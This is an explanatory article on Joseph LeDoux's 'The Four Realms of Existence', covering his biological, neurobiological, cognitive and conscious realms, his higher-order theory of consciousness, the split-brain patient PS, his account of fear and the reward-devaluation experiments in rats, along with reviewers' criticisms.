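# Joseph LeDoux's "The Four Realms of Existence" and its account of consciousness

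## The book and its four realms

*The Four Realms of Existence: A New Theory of Being Human* is a book by the American neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux about what a human being is. LeDoux describes each person as a combination of four realms, or ways of existing: biological, neurobiological, cognitive and conscious. He offers this scheme in place of the idea of a self and uses it to develop an account of how conscious experience arises in the brain. Harvard University Press published the book in October 2023.

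LeDoux did his doctorate in the 1970s under Michael Gazzaniga, an expert on split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. He then spent decades at New York University working out, in rats, how the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, controls responses to threat. He told the science journalist John Horgan (2026), in *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, that consciousness stayed a side interest for much of that time because he could not see in the early 1980s how to make a career of it.

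The book has 26 chapters in five parts. In the first part, LeDoux criticises existing ideas of self and personality and sketches his alternative. Each of the other four parts covers one realm. Reviewing the Polish edition in *Czy ciało „umózgowione” to kandydat na nowy paradygmat w nauce o poznaniu?*, the philosopher Joanna Janicka (2024) calls the book an essentially philosophical vision of the human being, built on evolutionary theory and neuroscience.

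### The case against the self

LeDoux holds that the understanding of human nature has advanced little beyond centuries-old ideas, and that psychiatry has suffered for it. He argues that attempts to improve substantially on the treatments of the 1950s and 1960s have repeatedly failed because psychiatry lacks a "rigorous, scientifically based understanding of what a human being is" (quoted by the psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh in *Book review*, 2026).

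LeDoux objects mainly to the words "self" and "personality". Psychologists use them as shorthand for many observed facts, such as how people remember their own past or how consistently they behave across situations. Over time, he argues, researchers began to treat the self as an entity inside the person that acts on the person's behalf, and then tried to explain that entity. According to Janicka, LeDoux thinks the mystery would disappear if people took "self" as an abstract description of the whole individual. He wants to keep the research findings but place them in a different framework. He told Horgan that while writing the book he came to see the self as "an unnecessary construct".

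The criticism of "self" is easier to accept than its link to psychiatry. Drug development may have stalled for many reasons, and the vagueness of "self" is not an obvious one. LeDoux has a sharper psychiatric argument, but it concerns the word "fear", which researchers have used for both an animal's defensive behaviour and a human feeling.

LeDoux replaces the self with the "ensemble of being", the changing combination of all four realms in one person. The ensemble "varies dynamically from moment to moment" (quoted from the book in Publishers Weekly's *The Four Realms of Existence*, 2023), depending on what each realm is doing. People could come to treat the ensemble as a thing, as they did the self, and LeDoux tries to prevent this by specifying what kind of emergence he means. In strong emergence, a whole that arises from simpler parts has powers of its own and acts on the world. Claims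 that the self has agency assume strong emergence, and LeDoux rejects them. Weak emergence is the uncontroversial observation that many complex things in nature form from simpler ones.

In the book's notes, which NYU hosts online, LeDoux places the ensemble on the weak side. He adds that if neuroscientists found brain activity that tracks the ensemble and tried to manipulate it, any effect would probably come from altering one of the realms, since the ensemble "is not a thing". The organism as a whole is what acts, and at the end of the book LeDoux assigns it moral and legal responsibility. He uses the word "self" only for the picture of who we are that each of us constructs and narrates.

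### What each realm adds

Biological existence depends on metabolism, which keeps the individual cell alive, and replication, which continues the species after that cell dies. Life began about 3.7 billion years ago. It requires homeostasis, the constant adjustment that keeps temperature, oxygen and glucose within the range in which cells can produce energy. Most organisms exist only in this realm.

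Animals add a nervous system. Neurons have long fibres that reach distant cells, and they use electrical signals, which travel much faster than chemicals diffusing from cell to cell. This lets animals control their bodies faster and more precisely than any other form of life can. In *Exploring the four realms of existence*, an interview with April Cashin-Garbutt (2023), LeDoux dated the first animals with nervous systems, ancestors of jellyfish, to about 700 million years ago; Lundh's summary of the book gives 800 million. Behaviour in the neurobiological realm is automatic. It includes reflexes, innate patterns of movement, conditioned responses and habits, so an animal can learn a good deal without what LeDoux defines as thinking.

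Some animals also form internal representations of their surroundings. LeDoux considers them cognitive beings because they use these representations to build mental models, which are internal simulations that predict what would happen if the animal acted in a certain way. The animal can therefore test a solution before risking it in the world. The simulation runs in working memory, the limited mental workspace where the brain briefly holds and uses information. LeDoux considers the lateral prefrontal cortex, part of the outer layer at the front of the brain, crucial to this workspace. Information from the senses and memory converges there, and return connections let the region steer processing in the areas that supplied it. He assumes that all of this can happen unconsciously.

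The conscious realm adds experience, which LeDoux defines as the capacity "to experience the world and one's relation to it". A creature without this realm could still remember, predict and choose, but it would not experience doing so.

Some of these boundaries are firmer than others. Cells and neurons are physical things that a biologist can look for. But in an interview for the *Recently Published Book Spotlight* series on the American Philosophical Association's blog, LeDoux conceded that no physical property identifies beyond doubt which organisms are cognitive or conscious. He added that his main purpose was always to explain how the four realms interact in human beings, not to sort the animals.

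### How the realms fit together

All four realms are, in LeDoux's phrase, "deep down, biological". When he writes that each realm "transcends" the one beneath it, he means that the higher realm is made of the lower one's materials, runs on its energy and can do things the lower one cannot. As he put it to Cashin-Garbutt, each realm "anatomically permeates and physiologically enables the level above it", and the higher realm improves the survival chances of the one below. For example, neurons are living cells that need oxygen and glucose, and the nervous system helps keep the body alive by finding food and regulating the heart.

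He took the pattern from a 1970s paper by the palaeontologist Alfred Sherwood Romer. As LeDoux explains in *My 3 Greatest Revelations*, Romer described every animal as an imperfect union of two beings: a "visceral" animal, essentially the gut and its appendages, and a "somatic" animal, most of the flesh and bone. Single-celled organisms already had visceral functions (metabolism) and somatic ones (sensing and moving) before any nervous system existed, and nervous systems evolved to support both. LeDoux concluded that new functions evolve out of old ones, and extended this idea upwards, from neural control to cognition and from cognition to consciousness. Romer's anatomy is evidence for the lowest of these steps but only an analogy for the others, which LeDoux has to argue for separately.

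An encounter with a snake shows how the four realms can operate at the same time. LeDoux himself uses freezing at the sight of a snake as an example of a response that comes from unconscious processes, and the rest of this example is inferred from his definitions. The walker's muscle cells are burning glucose, as they were before the snake appeared (biological). The walker stops dead and the heart races, because circuits that include the amygdala have set off a defensive response that needs no thought (neurobiological). Working memory combines the shape on the path with stored knowledge about snakes and simulates possible moves, predicting that a step back would increase the distance and a step forward would bring the ankle within reach. The walker backs away, perhaps without having consciously decided anything (cognitive). If the conscious realm is engaged too, the walker sees the snake,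 knows it is a snake and feels afraid, a feeling that LeDoux strictly distinguishes from the freezing. The heart keeps pounding while the walker plans and feels afraid.

### From defensive behaviour to three systems

The scheme began with work on responses to danger. In 2018 LeDoux and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw published *Surviving threats*, a paper classifying defensive behaviour in mammals. Research had concentrated on reactions that a threat elicits, and they pointed out that animals in danger also make active choices. They listed three kinds of reaction (reflexes, fixed reactions and habits) and three kinds of goal-directed action. In the first kind of action, the animal has linked an action directly with an outcome. In the other two, it forecasts the outcome, either implicitly or explicitly.

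When LeDoux retold this history to the Blog of the APA he gave five levels instead of six, with goal-directed action divided only by whether it is under conscious control. He called the levels the foundation of the four realms idea, and in the book he distributed them over the three realms that require a nervous system:

| Behaviour | Realm | System of control |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | Neurobiological | A |
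| Fixed action patterns | Neurobiological | A |
| Habits | Neurobiological | A |
| Goal-directed behaviour without conscious control | Cognitive | B |
| Consciously controlled goal-directed behaviour | Conscious | C |

The letters in the last column are LeDoux's revision of a better-known division, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between two ways the mind works. System 1 is fast, unconscious and uses little energy. System 2 is slow and deliberate, draws on working memory and uses a lot of energy. LeDoux came to see System 1 as a "grab-bag" because it held whatever was not conscious. It grouped the knee-jerk reflex with the unconscious work of putting a sentence together, although that work draws on knowledge and serves a purpose. Most people usually speak without choosing each word, so this grouping misclassifies a large amount of thinking.

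LeDoux's System A covers control that needs neither cognition nor consciousness, System B uses cognition without consciousness, and System C uses both. This improves on Kahneman's division by separating two questions: whether a behaviour depends on an internal representation of its goal, and whether the person is aware of controlling it. Experimenters can already answer the first in rats, with a test that distinguishes habit from the pursuit of a goal. The second is much harder. LeDoux says that an observer could not know, at a given moment, whether conscious or unconscious processes control what someone says or does. The distinction between A and B therefore has better experimental support than the one between B and C, on which the separateness of the conscious realm depends.

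### How reviewers judged the scheme

Early reviews were favorable. Publishers Weekly called the book "rigorously scientific yet eminently readable" and praised LeDoux for explaining the mind without appealing to a soul or reducing people to their physical parts. In a *Nature* essay that also discussed machine consciousness, the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik found the cognitive realm "especially thought-provoking". In the extract that NYU (2023) reproduces, she describes the realms as "four basic varieties of life on Earth". That description fits how the scheme sorts organisms, but it leaves out a point that matters to LeDoux, that one human being lives in all four realms at once.

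The publisher of LeDoux's book quotes the friendlier lines from its reviews. One is the psychologist Susan Blackmore's praise in *New Scientist* for "excellent accounts of the evolution of brain structures and cognitive abilities". The summary at the head of her review, *How do two new books on consciousness close in on the elusive field?* (Blackmore, 2023), which also covers a book by John Parrington, is less enthusiastic. It says that both books tell the reader a lot about cognition, brain structure and evolution, but that "most of all" they demonstrate how far the study of consciousness still has to go. The publisher also quotes Simon Brown's review in *Philosophical Psychology*, *How our minds might fit together* (Brown, 2024), using the words "provocative and stimulating" and a remark about the book's "big picture perspective", neither of which implies that he accepts the theory.

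### Why four?

In his review, Lundh calls the book thought-provoking but doubts that four is the right number of realms. He asks why there is no physical realm, since people are physical objects as well as living ones, and why the nervous system gets its own realm when it is part of the body. A separate neural realm would make sense to him if nervous systems had introduced something new in kind, such as feelings. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks they did, and counts hunger, thirst and pain among the earliest feelings. LeDoux describes much the same signalling between body and brain but leaves feelings out of his description.

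LeDoux says that the workings of the cognitive realm "must be inferred from other properties, most typically from behavior", and that nobody experiences them. Lundh asks why something that can be neither observed from outside nor experienced should be called a realm of existence. He suggests that mental contents a person can bring to awareness could join the conscious realm, and processes that never reach awareness could go to the biological one.

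LeDoux has answers to most of these objections, though he did not write them as replies to Lundh. His scheme concerns the ways in which organisms exist, and physical properties already separate organisms from non-living matter. A physical realm would add only what a person shares with a stone. Nerves justify a separate realm because they make fast, precise control possible and only animals have them. Inference from behaviour is a respectable way to establish that cognition exists, and experimenters can show that two rats pressing the same bar are doing it for different reasons. This answers the charge that the cognitive realm is unobservable, but it does not settle whether "realm of existence" is the right name for processes that other scientists would simply call unconscious thinking.

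Other writers, working from much the same facts, propose three divisions instead of four. Damasio's are being, feeling and knowing. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka distinguish non-sentient, sentient and rational modes of being, modelled on Aristotle's three kinds of soul. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger distinguishes a reactive body, an unconscious self-representation and a conscious one, a scheme LeDoux considers perhaps the closest to his own. The number seems to depend on which differences an author finds important. LeDoux has four because he is convinced that a great deal of thinking happens without any experience, and a reader who doubts that will see little reason for a separate cognitive realm.

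LeDoux acknowledges a case for adding social and cultural realms to his four, but rejects it because he considers society and culture "things done with cognitive and conscious realms". Janicka objects that language, norms, values and institutions seem not to be determined by biology alone, and that a theory that gives them no standing of their own risks reducing people to their biology. She finds this problem most serious where LeDoux claims room for free will and moral responsibility. His reply explains reasonably well where culture comes from, since only creatures that think can have laws, but it is weaker on culture's later effects, because a law can outlive its drafters and keep shaping how people think.

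### The "embrained" body

Many philosophers and psychologists hold that cognition is embodied, meaning that thinking depends on the build and activity of the whole body as well as the brain. LeDoux argues instead that "the body is 'embrained'". He writes that cognition and the body interact through the nervous system's representation of the body, which cognition then represents again. Some of the results may reach conscious experience.

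Lundh finds the claim at odds with LeDoux's own account of evolution. A jellyfish is radial, with a top and a bottom but no front, back, left or right. When touched, it contracts muscles all over its body and moves off in no particular direction, which requires only a diffuse net of nerves. Around 630 million years ago, animals with two matching sides appeared. Such an animal can turn left when danger comes from the right, but only if a brain coordinates muscles in different parts of its body. LeDoux himself says that these bodies "needed more than a nerve net". The change in body shape therefore came first and drove the change in the nervous system. LeDoux tells a similar story about mammals, in which the position of the legs and the energy that warm blood requires helped bring about model-based thinking.

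The two positions are partly compatible, because LeDoux's slogan describes how a body figures in its owner's mind now, while Lundh's examples concern how such minds came to exist. But if the slogan means that the body matters to the mind only as something represented, it conflicts with the rest of the book. LeDoux's own rule is that the biological realm enables the realms above it, and it does this by supplying them with oxygen and glucose, whether or not the brain represents either.

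## How the book explains conscious experience

People use "consciousness" to mean at least two things, and LeDoux sets out to explain only one, mental state consciousness. This is experience itself, which only the conscious realm adds. Creature consciousness means being alive, awake and responsive to one's surroundings. He assigns it to the neurobiological realm because every animal with a nervous system has it, unless it is in a coma or has severe brain damage.

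In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) shows how easily wakefulness is confused with conscious experience. A much-cited paper by the neuroscientist Björn Merker drew on patients who had very little cortex because of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, but who still responded to their surroundings. LeDoux objects that these responses show only that the patients were awake, not whether they experienced anything.

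### Higher-order theory and its rivals

Researchers disagree about what the brain must do with a sensation before a person experiences it. According to first-order theories, activity in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is enough for someone to see an apple consciously, and the prefrontal cortex only lets them think and talk about it. According to global workspace theory, seeing becomes conscious when the prefrontal cortex and connected areas amplify the visual signal and broadcast it for use in memory, speech and planning. LeDoux favours higher-order theory, the view that a mental state is conscious only when another state in the same mind represents it. In the usual version, the visual cortex registers the apple, and the lateral prefrontal cortex represents that visual state.

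Higher-order theory has some experimental support. The review *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes studies in which people performed a task equally well whether or not they were aware of what they were shown, so better performance could not explain differences in brain activity. Awareness was associated with activity in part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. Researchers still disagree about how consistent this finding is and what it means.

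LeDoux thinks the usual version of higher-order theory involves too few brain areas and leaves out memory. Nobody is born knowing what an apple is, he told Cashin-Garbutt, so the visual cortex has to work with areas that store what a person has learned. He calls his alternative the multi-state hierarchical higher-order theory. Closer To Truth's *LeDoux's Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness* quotes the book's list of its four levels. The last column below applies these levels to the apple, using the functions that LeDoux's 2022 paper gives for each group of areas.

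| Level | Brain areas | Contribution to seeing an apple |
|---|---|---|
| Primary lower-order | Sensory cortex | Colour and shape |
| Secondary lower-order | Memory areas and other meeting points in the temporal and parietal lobes | Knowledge that this is a fruit called an apple |
| Sub-higher-order | Prefrontal areas on the inner wall of the brain, and the insula | The apple's value and signals from the body, such as hunger |
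| Higher-order | Granular prefrontal cortex, named after a layer of small cells | A mental model that combines the rest |

The connections overlap a good deal. LeDoux expects brain areas with a minor part in experience to take on a larger one when the dominant areas fail. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a patient who loses one prefrontal area and still has experiences is not evidence against it. LeDoux told the Blog of the APA that his account is more a framework than a theory, and that people who favour other theories can use it too.

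LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown had already changed higher-order theory in another way. People have vivid experiences when they remember or imagine an apple that is not there, so the state that the brain represents need not come from the senses. LeDoux and Brown therefore proposed two steps, which *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* summarises. The brain first forms an unconscious representation that combines the sensory information, represented again, with memories. It then represents the result, which produces the experience. In the book, these two steps become two mental models.

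### Two mental models and a conversation

Suppose Anna is listening to a friend describe a holiday in Greece. Her sensory cortex processes the friend's voice and face, and her memory supplies what she knows about the friend, about Greece and about how such conversations usually go. LeDoux calls her knowledge of how such conversations go a schema, a collection of memories about one kind of situation. Anna's brain combines all of this in working memory into a model of the conversation, which LeDoux calls pre-conscious because it can contribute to her experience but she does not experience the model itself.

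The pre-conscious model generates a running narrative of what is going on. The narrative is in neither words nor pictures. LeDoux thinks it is in mentalese, an inner code of thought that the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in the 1970s. Since the code belongs to no particular sense or language, very different parts of the brain can use it. LeDoux compares the narrative to a river that splits into three channels:

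- **Speech.** The narrative reaches language circuits in the cortex, and Anna asks "Was it hot?" without having picked the words.
- **Action.** It reaches the basal ganglia, deep structures that help to control movement, and the motor cortex. Anna picks up her glass.
- **Consciousness.** It stays within prefrontal working memory and fills another mental model, the conscious one. Anna experiences the conversation, including her own question.

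The conscious model then sends a summary of Anna's experience back to the pre-conscious model, so what she is aware of now influences what she will be aware of next. LeDoux thinks signals have to keep circulating in this way between brain areas for an experience to form and last.

The conscious model can also direct speech and action deliberately. In a passage that Lundh quotes, LeDoux says people can hold a conversation using only schemas until "the topic veers, or you disagree with the other person". If the friend makes a rude remark about Greeks, Anna may stop, consider whether to object and choose her words. LeDoux thinks such moments are the exception because conscious control uses a lot of energy.

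If LeDoux is right, one unconscious narrative produces speech and experience in parallel. He told Horgan that this is why what people say, do and experience do not always agree. The account also shapes his view of free will, which is that the feeling of having chosen an action is an illusion when the pre-conscious model produces the action but accurate when the conscious model does. He suggests that AI tools might help to distinguish the two cases by finding features of each in what people say.

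LeDoux's main evidence is the everyday observation that sentences come out fully formed. This is a good reason to think that much of speaking is unconscious, but a weaker reason to believe in mentalese, or in two models rather than one model of which a person is partly aware. LeDoux described the idea to Horgan as a "work in progress".

The two models also face an old problem for higher-order theory. In *The hatching of consciousness*, a review of LeDoux's previous book, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2021) imagines someone who perceives a blue sky while the higher-order state represents a red one. If the person experiences blue, the higher-order state seems to contribute nothing to the experience. If the person experiences red, then experience can only be as detailed as the higher-order state. Yet people can see about a million colours and have concepts for very few of them. Birch complained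 that LeDoux had not engaged with such criticisms. Mentalese makes this problem more pressing, because a conceptual code shared by all the senses seems badly suited to representing the difference between two nearly identical blues.

### Patient PS

LeDoux traces the two models back to PS, a split-brain patient he studied for his doctorate. Surgeons had disconnected PS's hemispheres to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. People who have had this operation usually seem undivided. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* explains that the hemispheres still share a brainstem, and that patients turn their heads so both hemispheres see the same things, or talk aloud so both hear. The division shows only when experimenters prevent these behaviors.

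In the best-known test, the experimenters flashed a picture of a chicken claw to PS's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. Then they asked him to point to matching pictures on cards that both hemispheres could see. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken. His left hand chose a shovel, to go with the snow. When they asked him about the shovel, only his left hemisphere could speak, and it had not seen the snow. He answered immediately, according to Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*. According to Gazzaniga's caption to the test, on a Planetary Society page, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that the shovel was for cleaning the chicken shed.

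Unusually, PS had extensive language abilities in both hemispheres. In *A divided mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) concluded that each hemisphere seemed to be conscious, and that human consciousness is closely tied to language. Gazzaniga and LeDoux also came to think that everyone does what PS was doing. In their view, the brain starts many actions unconsciously, and people then tell themselves a story about those actions that preserves their sense of being a single agent.

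The book keeps this conclusion and adds a sequence of events. According to LeDoux's account for the Blog of the APA, PS first had a vague feeling that something was wrong, because his talking hemisphere had not chosen the shovel. A pre-conscious model quickly formed and produced a narrative in mentalese, and PS told the story about the chicken shed without consciously working it out or deciding to say it. The same narrative gave rise to a conscious model, in which the spoken story counted as an adequate explanation. The feeling of wrongness then faded, and PS felt that he was in charge.

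PS's answer shows that a person can explain an action promptly and sincerely and still be wrong about its cause. That one case is enough to make a feeling of certainty poor evidence about why someone did something, but it is much weaker evidence that healthy people make this mistake all the time. Myers (1984) argues that such patients probably represent the normal brain, since both hemispheres are intact. But Myers also notes that there are few patients, that they differ from one another, and that years of epilepsy or the missing connections may have changed how their brains work.

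The test also did not measure anything that could distinguish two mental models from some other mechanism. LeDoux fitted the models to the case about half a century later, and his new account describes only the hemisphere that talked. He does not discuss there whether the hemisphere that chose the shovel had its own conscious model, although he and his colleagues had called both hemispheres conscious in 1977. Philosophers still disagree about this. In *Split brains*, Schechter (2017) argues that much of the resistance to the idea of two minds arises because a split-brain patient seems to be one person.

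### Three kinds of experience

The feeling of wrongness that LeDoux attributes to PS fits into a classification by the Canadian memory researcher Endel Tulving, who linked three kinds of consciousness to three kinds of memory. Anoetic consciousness is vague feeling without explicit knowledge and goes with procedural memory, which is used for skills and habits. Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts and goes with semantic memory. Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself in time and depends on episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through.

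LeDoux gives the example of coming home. People do not have to remind themselves that the place is theirs, because it feels familiar, and this feeling is anoetic. Suppose someone comes in and the hall feels wrong. Noticing that the lamp is on, and knowing that lamps do not switch themselves on, is noetic. Remembering switching it off that morning, and picturing what might be waiting upstairs, is autonoetic.

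LeDoux ranks the three kinds of consciousness by how much energy they use. Anoetic consciousness, the default, is "low-energy." Noetic consciousness requires more, and the brain uses it when a person needs explicit facts, for example to check whether a feeling of wrongness is justified. Autonoetic consciousness is "super-high-energy" and occurs only when people draw on episodic memory to understand their own part in a situation.

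Anoetic feelings, though vague, are important to the theory. They include the sense that one's body and thoughts are one's own, which some people lose through brain damage. LeDoux writes that anoetic consciousness is what makes the other two kinds "feel like something in us". On this view, knowledge of facts and memories of one's past supply the content of experience, and anoetic consciousness, which is more basic, supplies the feeling.

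### Fear

LeDoux's best-known claim about feelings is that the amygdala belongs to a defensive survival circuit, which detects danger and sets off freezing, a racing heart and other responses without needing any feeling of fear. He proposed the circuit's name in 2012. For decades scientists and journalists called the amygdala the brain's fear centre, often citing his work on rats, and he admits that his earlier writing was not always as clear as it should have been.

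On LeDoux's account, information about a threat takes two routes from the sensory system. One leads to the amygdala and produces bodily responses such as freezing. The other leads to the cortex, where the brain combines the information with memories and signals from the aroused body to form a conscious feeling. Because both routes start from the same event at about the same time, people conclude that they froze because they were afraid, which LeDoux thinks mistakes a correlation for a cause.

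His 2022 paper cites three lines of evidence. When experimenters show threatening pictures too briefly for people to notice, the amygdala becomes active and the body reacts, but people report neither seeing a picture nor having a feeling. Similarly, people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, respond to objects they say they cannot see. And some people with a damaged amygdala can still have emotional experiences. The blindsight evidence is the least secure, since a minority of researchers think these patients have faint conscious vision. Together, the findings make a good case that the response and the feeling can occur separately.

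LeDoux defines fear as an autonoetic experience, which means that a person must recognise that a snake is dangerous and also grasp that "I" am the one in danger. He points out that people fear hunger on a mountainside, an infectious disease or losing a job, and he doubts that any single inborn circuit could account for all of these fears. He also gives language a large role. A person can feel aroused or distressed without an emotion word, but labels "are required to feel the emotion named by the label". A vague unease can become fear as the person learns more about the situation and names the feeling.

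This is the basis of his argument about psychiatry. Drug companies looked for compounds that made rats less timid, assuming that one circuit produces both timid behaviour and the feeling of fear. If the two depend on different circuits, such a drug may make a patient less jittery and less inclined to avoid things, but leave them just as anxious. LeDoux grants that some drugs help some people, but he suspects that they often do so indirectly, because a calmer body gives the brain less to be anxious about, or because a sedative dulls emotion in general. His critics Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington replied that giving such weight to subjective experience would take psychiatry back to its dark ages. However, patients usually seek help because of how they feel, so a treatment that changes only their behaviour leaves part of the problem untreated.

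### Must a feeling have a name?

Lundh accepts that naming a feeling can change it, but he doubts that people must label feelings other than fear, such as anger, joy, hunger, pain or tiredness, before they can feel them. He points out that in LeDoux's own account, a person feels arousal before calling it fear. He suggests distinguishing between having a feeling and knowing that one has it, as Damasio does.

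Part of this dispute is about definitions. LeDoux can define fear to include understanding that one is in danger, in which case a terrified person without that understanding has some other feeling. Pain is a harder case for his account. A tooth can hurt without the person having the word "toothache", and that hurt is what most people mean by pain. LeDoux could fit the unlabelled hurt into his scheme by calling it anoetic, but then some of the strongest feelings would need neither a label nor a mental picture of oneself, and fear would look like a special case.

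### What makes the conscious model conscious?

Lundh's most serious objection concerns the two models. LeDoux defines the cognitive realm by the ability to build mental models, so both should belong to it, and Lundh asks why a person experiences only one. Perhaps the conscious model represents the contents of the pre-conscious one again, but Lundh asks why that would be anything more than additional cognition, with the mind keeping track of its own thinking. LeDoux himself calls autonoetic consciousness "a very sophisticated form of mental modeling".

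LeDoux admits that working memory and mental models are not "sufficient for a conscious experience to occur". Lundh takes what is missing to be the narrative in mentalese, but that cannot be the whole answer, because it also drives speech and action that nobody experiences as deliberate.

Anoetic feeling is a more promising candidate, since LeDoux says it gives the other kinds of consciousness their felt quality. But in his 2022 paper he wrote that anoetic consciousness does not depend on mental models. If so, the felt quality of experience comes from outside the two-model mechanism. In the book he places anoetic feelings inside the conscious model, but this does not explain why that model has feelings and the other does not.

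Lundh also suggests that LeDoux may have the order of the realms wrong. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that an animal needs consciousness to learn about new and complex combinations of stimuli, though it can often unconsciously use what it has learned. If building a mental model requires such learning, then consciousness had to exist before model-based thinking, and the conscious realm could not have grown out of the cognitive one. This argument depends on their hypothesis, which LeDoux need not accept. But he says he assumes that all the work of a mental model can happen unconsciously.

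The two models are best read as an account of where the contents of experience come from and how those contents affect what people say and do. They leave open why there is any experience at all. That gap is easier to forgive given what LeDoux told Cashin-Garbutt in 2023: "I am not trying to solve the problem of consciousness". He also said he did not think science was ready to solve it.

### LeDoux and Dennett on illusion

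The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed closing the gap by denying that anything is missing. In the book's notes, LeDoux says that he and Dennett seem to agree about cognition, which both describe as using simulations to choose between actions. They disagree about consciousness. As LeDoux describes it, Dennett sees consciousness as an illusion that results from "high level cognition fooling itself". LeDoux holds that it rises above cognition and adds value to thought, feeling, choice and action.

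In June 2026 Horgan asked LeDoux whether he agreed with Dennett that consciousness is an illusion, and LeDoux answered "Yes!" He then described PS, whose left hemisphere made up "a kind of illusion" to explain what the right had done. The example supports a narrower claim than his answer suggests. PS was wrong about why he had chosen the shovel, but a person can be wrong about that and still have a real experience of choosing. In the same answer LeDoux described a conscious model that produces conscious experiences and feeds back into what the person does next, much as he had in the book. He seems to agree with Dennett that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often illusory, while still holding that the experience itself is real.

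## Which realms humans share with other animals

Every organism exists in the biological realm, and nearly every animal is in the neurobiological realm too. Sponges are the main doubtful case because they have no nerves, although their ancestors may have had them. LeDoux places mammals and at least some birds in the cognitive realm. Humans are the only animals he is certain belong in the conscious realm, but he thinks some others probably have experiences of their own.

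### Behaviour without thought

Organisms behaved long before any of them had nerves. Bacteria move towards useful chemicals and away from harmful ones, and single-celled protozoa can learn in simple ways. LeDoux concludes that behaviour began as one way cells stayed alive, and that it is not fundamentally psychological. All organisms have to find energy, manage their fluids, avoid harm and reproduce, and how each species does so depends on its body.

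Nerves made behaviour faster without adding thought. Jellyfish, LeDoux says in a passage quoted by Lundh, "don't actually 'perceive' the food or the predator as such". Sensors in their skin respond to chemicals in food and make them move toward it. The central brain of a bilaterally symmetrical animal, such as a flatworm, adds a sense of direction and can also run fixed action patterns, which are more complex than reflexes but still start automatically when the right stimulus appears. These animals also learn to stop reacting to a harmless touch, to connect a signal with what usually follows it, and to repeat what has worked.

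An animal can search efficiently without a plan. In area-restricted search, an animal that has just found food keeps looking close by, then moves further away when it stops finding any. LeDoux counts this as neurobiological control because the animal does not need to represent anything absent, even though it may seem to expect more food nearby.

### The devaluation test

A goal-directed action can look exactly like a habit. A rat may press a bar because it wants the food, or because the sight of the bar now triggers pressing. LeDoux told Cashin-Garbutt that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine worked out at Cambridge in the 1990s how to tell the two apart. They made the food less valuable after the rat had learned to press for it.

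The idea goes back to 1981, when Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then spoiled the pellets' appeal by pairing them with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. Later experimenters often just let the rats eat their fill. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* (2019) describes a typical procedure:

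1. **Training.** Rats learn two actions. One earns grain pellets and the other earns sucrose pellets.
2. **Devaluation.** The day after training ends, each rat has an hour with 15 grams of one of the foods. Half the rats get grain and half get sucrose.
3. **Test.** Immediately afterwards, the rat has ten minutes in which it can perform both actions, but neither produces any food.
4. **Check.** The rat then gets ten grams of each food for ten minutes, so that the experimenters can confirm that it has lost its appetite for the one it ate earlier.

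The experimenters later repeat the test with the other food. Using two foods rules out general fullness, because a full rat would do less of both actions. They also withhold food during the test, because if pressing still produced pellets, the rat could discover on the spot that it no longer wanted them. Without that feedback, a rat that cuts back on the right action must remember which food the action used to bring and connect that memory with its present lack of appetite for it. LeDoux therefore takes this as evidence that the rat represents its goal. On his account, a rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. Reward has strengthened the link between seeing the bar and pressing it, and since that link contains no information about the food, a change in the food's value doesn't affect the pressing.

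The test also works in mice. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink, and pressed less after 45 minutes with that flavour than after 45 minutes with a different one. A rat that keeps pressing after the food loses its value is not using the food's current value, but it may not have a settled habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) describes rats whose pressing did not depend on the food's value at the start of learning, before a habit would normally have had time to form.

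Stopping also shows only that a rat acts for a goal, not that it simulates the outcome, which LeDoux's cognitive realm requires. A full rat could stop pressing merely because it remembers that this bar brings that food, so evidence of simulation has to come from elsewhere. LeDoux's own classification with Daw separated such direct links between an action and an outcome from forecasts of the outcome.

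Some evidence about which realms humans share with other animals comes from research on threats. The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck and how to move it forward* describes animals that learned to avoid both direct and indirect predictors of an unpleasant experience. A model in the medial prefrontal cortex linked both kinds of predictor to the experience. This supports LeDoux's view that mammals build models, but the same model coordinated networks in the amygdala, which he assigns to the neurobiological realm. At least some defensive behaviour therefore seems to involve both the cognitive and neurobiological realms.

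### Which animals build mental models?

LeDoux considers it well established that mammals can simulate the results of possible actions when they pursue a goal. Among birds, the best evidence comes from corvids, the crow family. LeDoux points out that they remember where and when they stored food and retrieve older items before newer ones, an order that a mere habit of visiting hiding places would not explain.

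LeDoux finds no comparable ability in fish, amphibians or reptiles, although these animals learn and some form spatial maps. According to Lundh, LeDoux distinguishes between following a map to food and using it to predict the results of different trips. Both rely on cells in the hippocampus that track location, but only the second counts as cognitive. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to an animal that simply swims to the right place. LeDoux also writes of a "paucity of research" with tests that change the value of a reward, so the case for excluding these animals is weaker than the case for including mammals.

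Bees and octopuses belong to a branch of animals that separated from the ancestors of vertebrates more than 600 million years ago. LeDoux does not examine their cognition in detail, because he is tracing the ancestry of the human mind, which does not include them. In the book's notes he says their abilities seem to be model-free, meaning they depend on present stimuli and past rewards. Birch found a similar neglect of invertebrates "striking" in LeDoux's previous book. He asked why LeDoux was willing to speculate about consciousness in birds, which have no layered cortex, but not in octopuses. Birch himself notes that part of a bird's forebrain is organised much like a mammal's cortex. LeDoux could cite this as a reason to expect similar mechanisms in birds, but it is not evidence that octopuses lack a different mechanism that does the same job.

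### The warm-blood hypothesis

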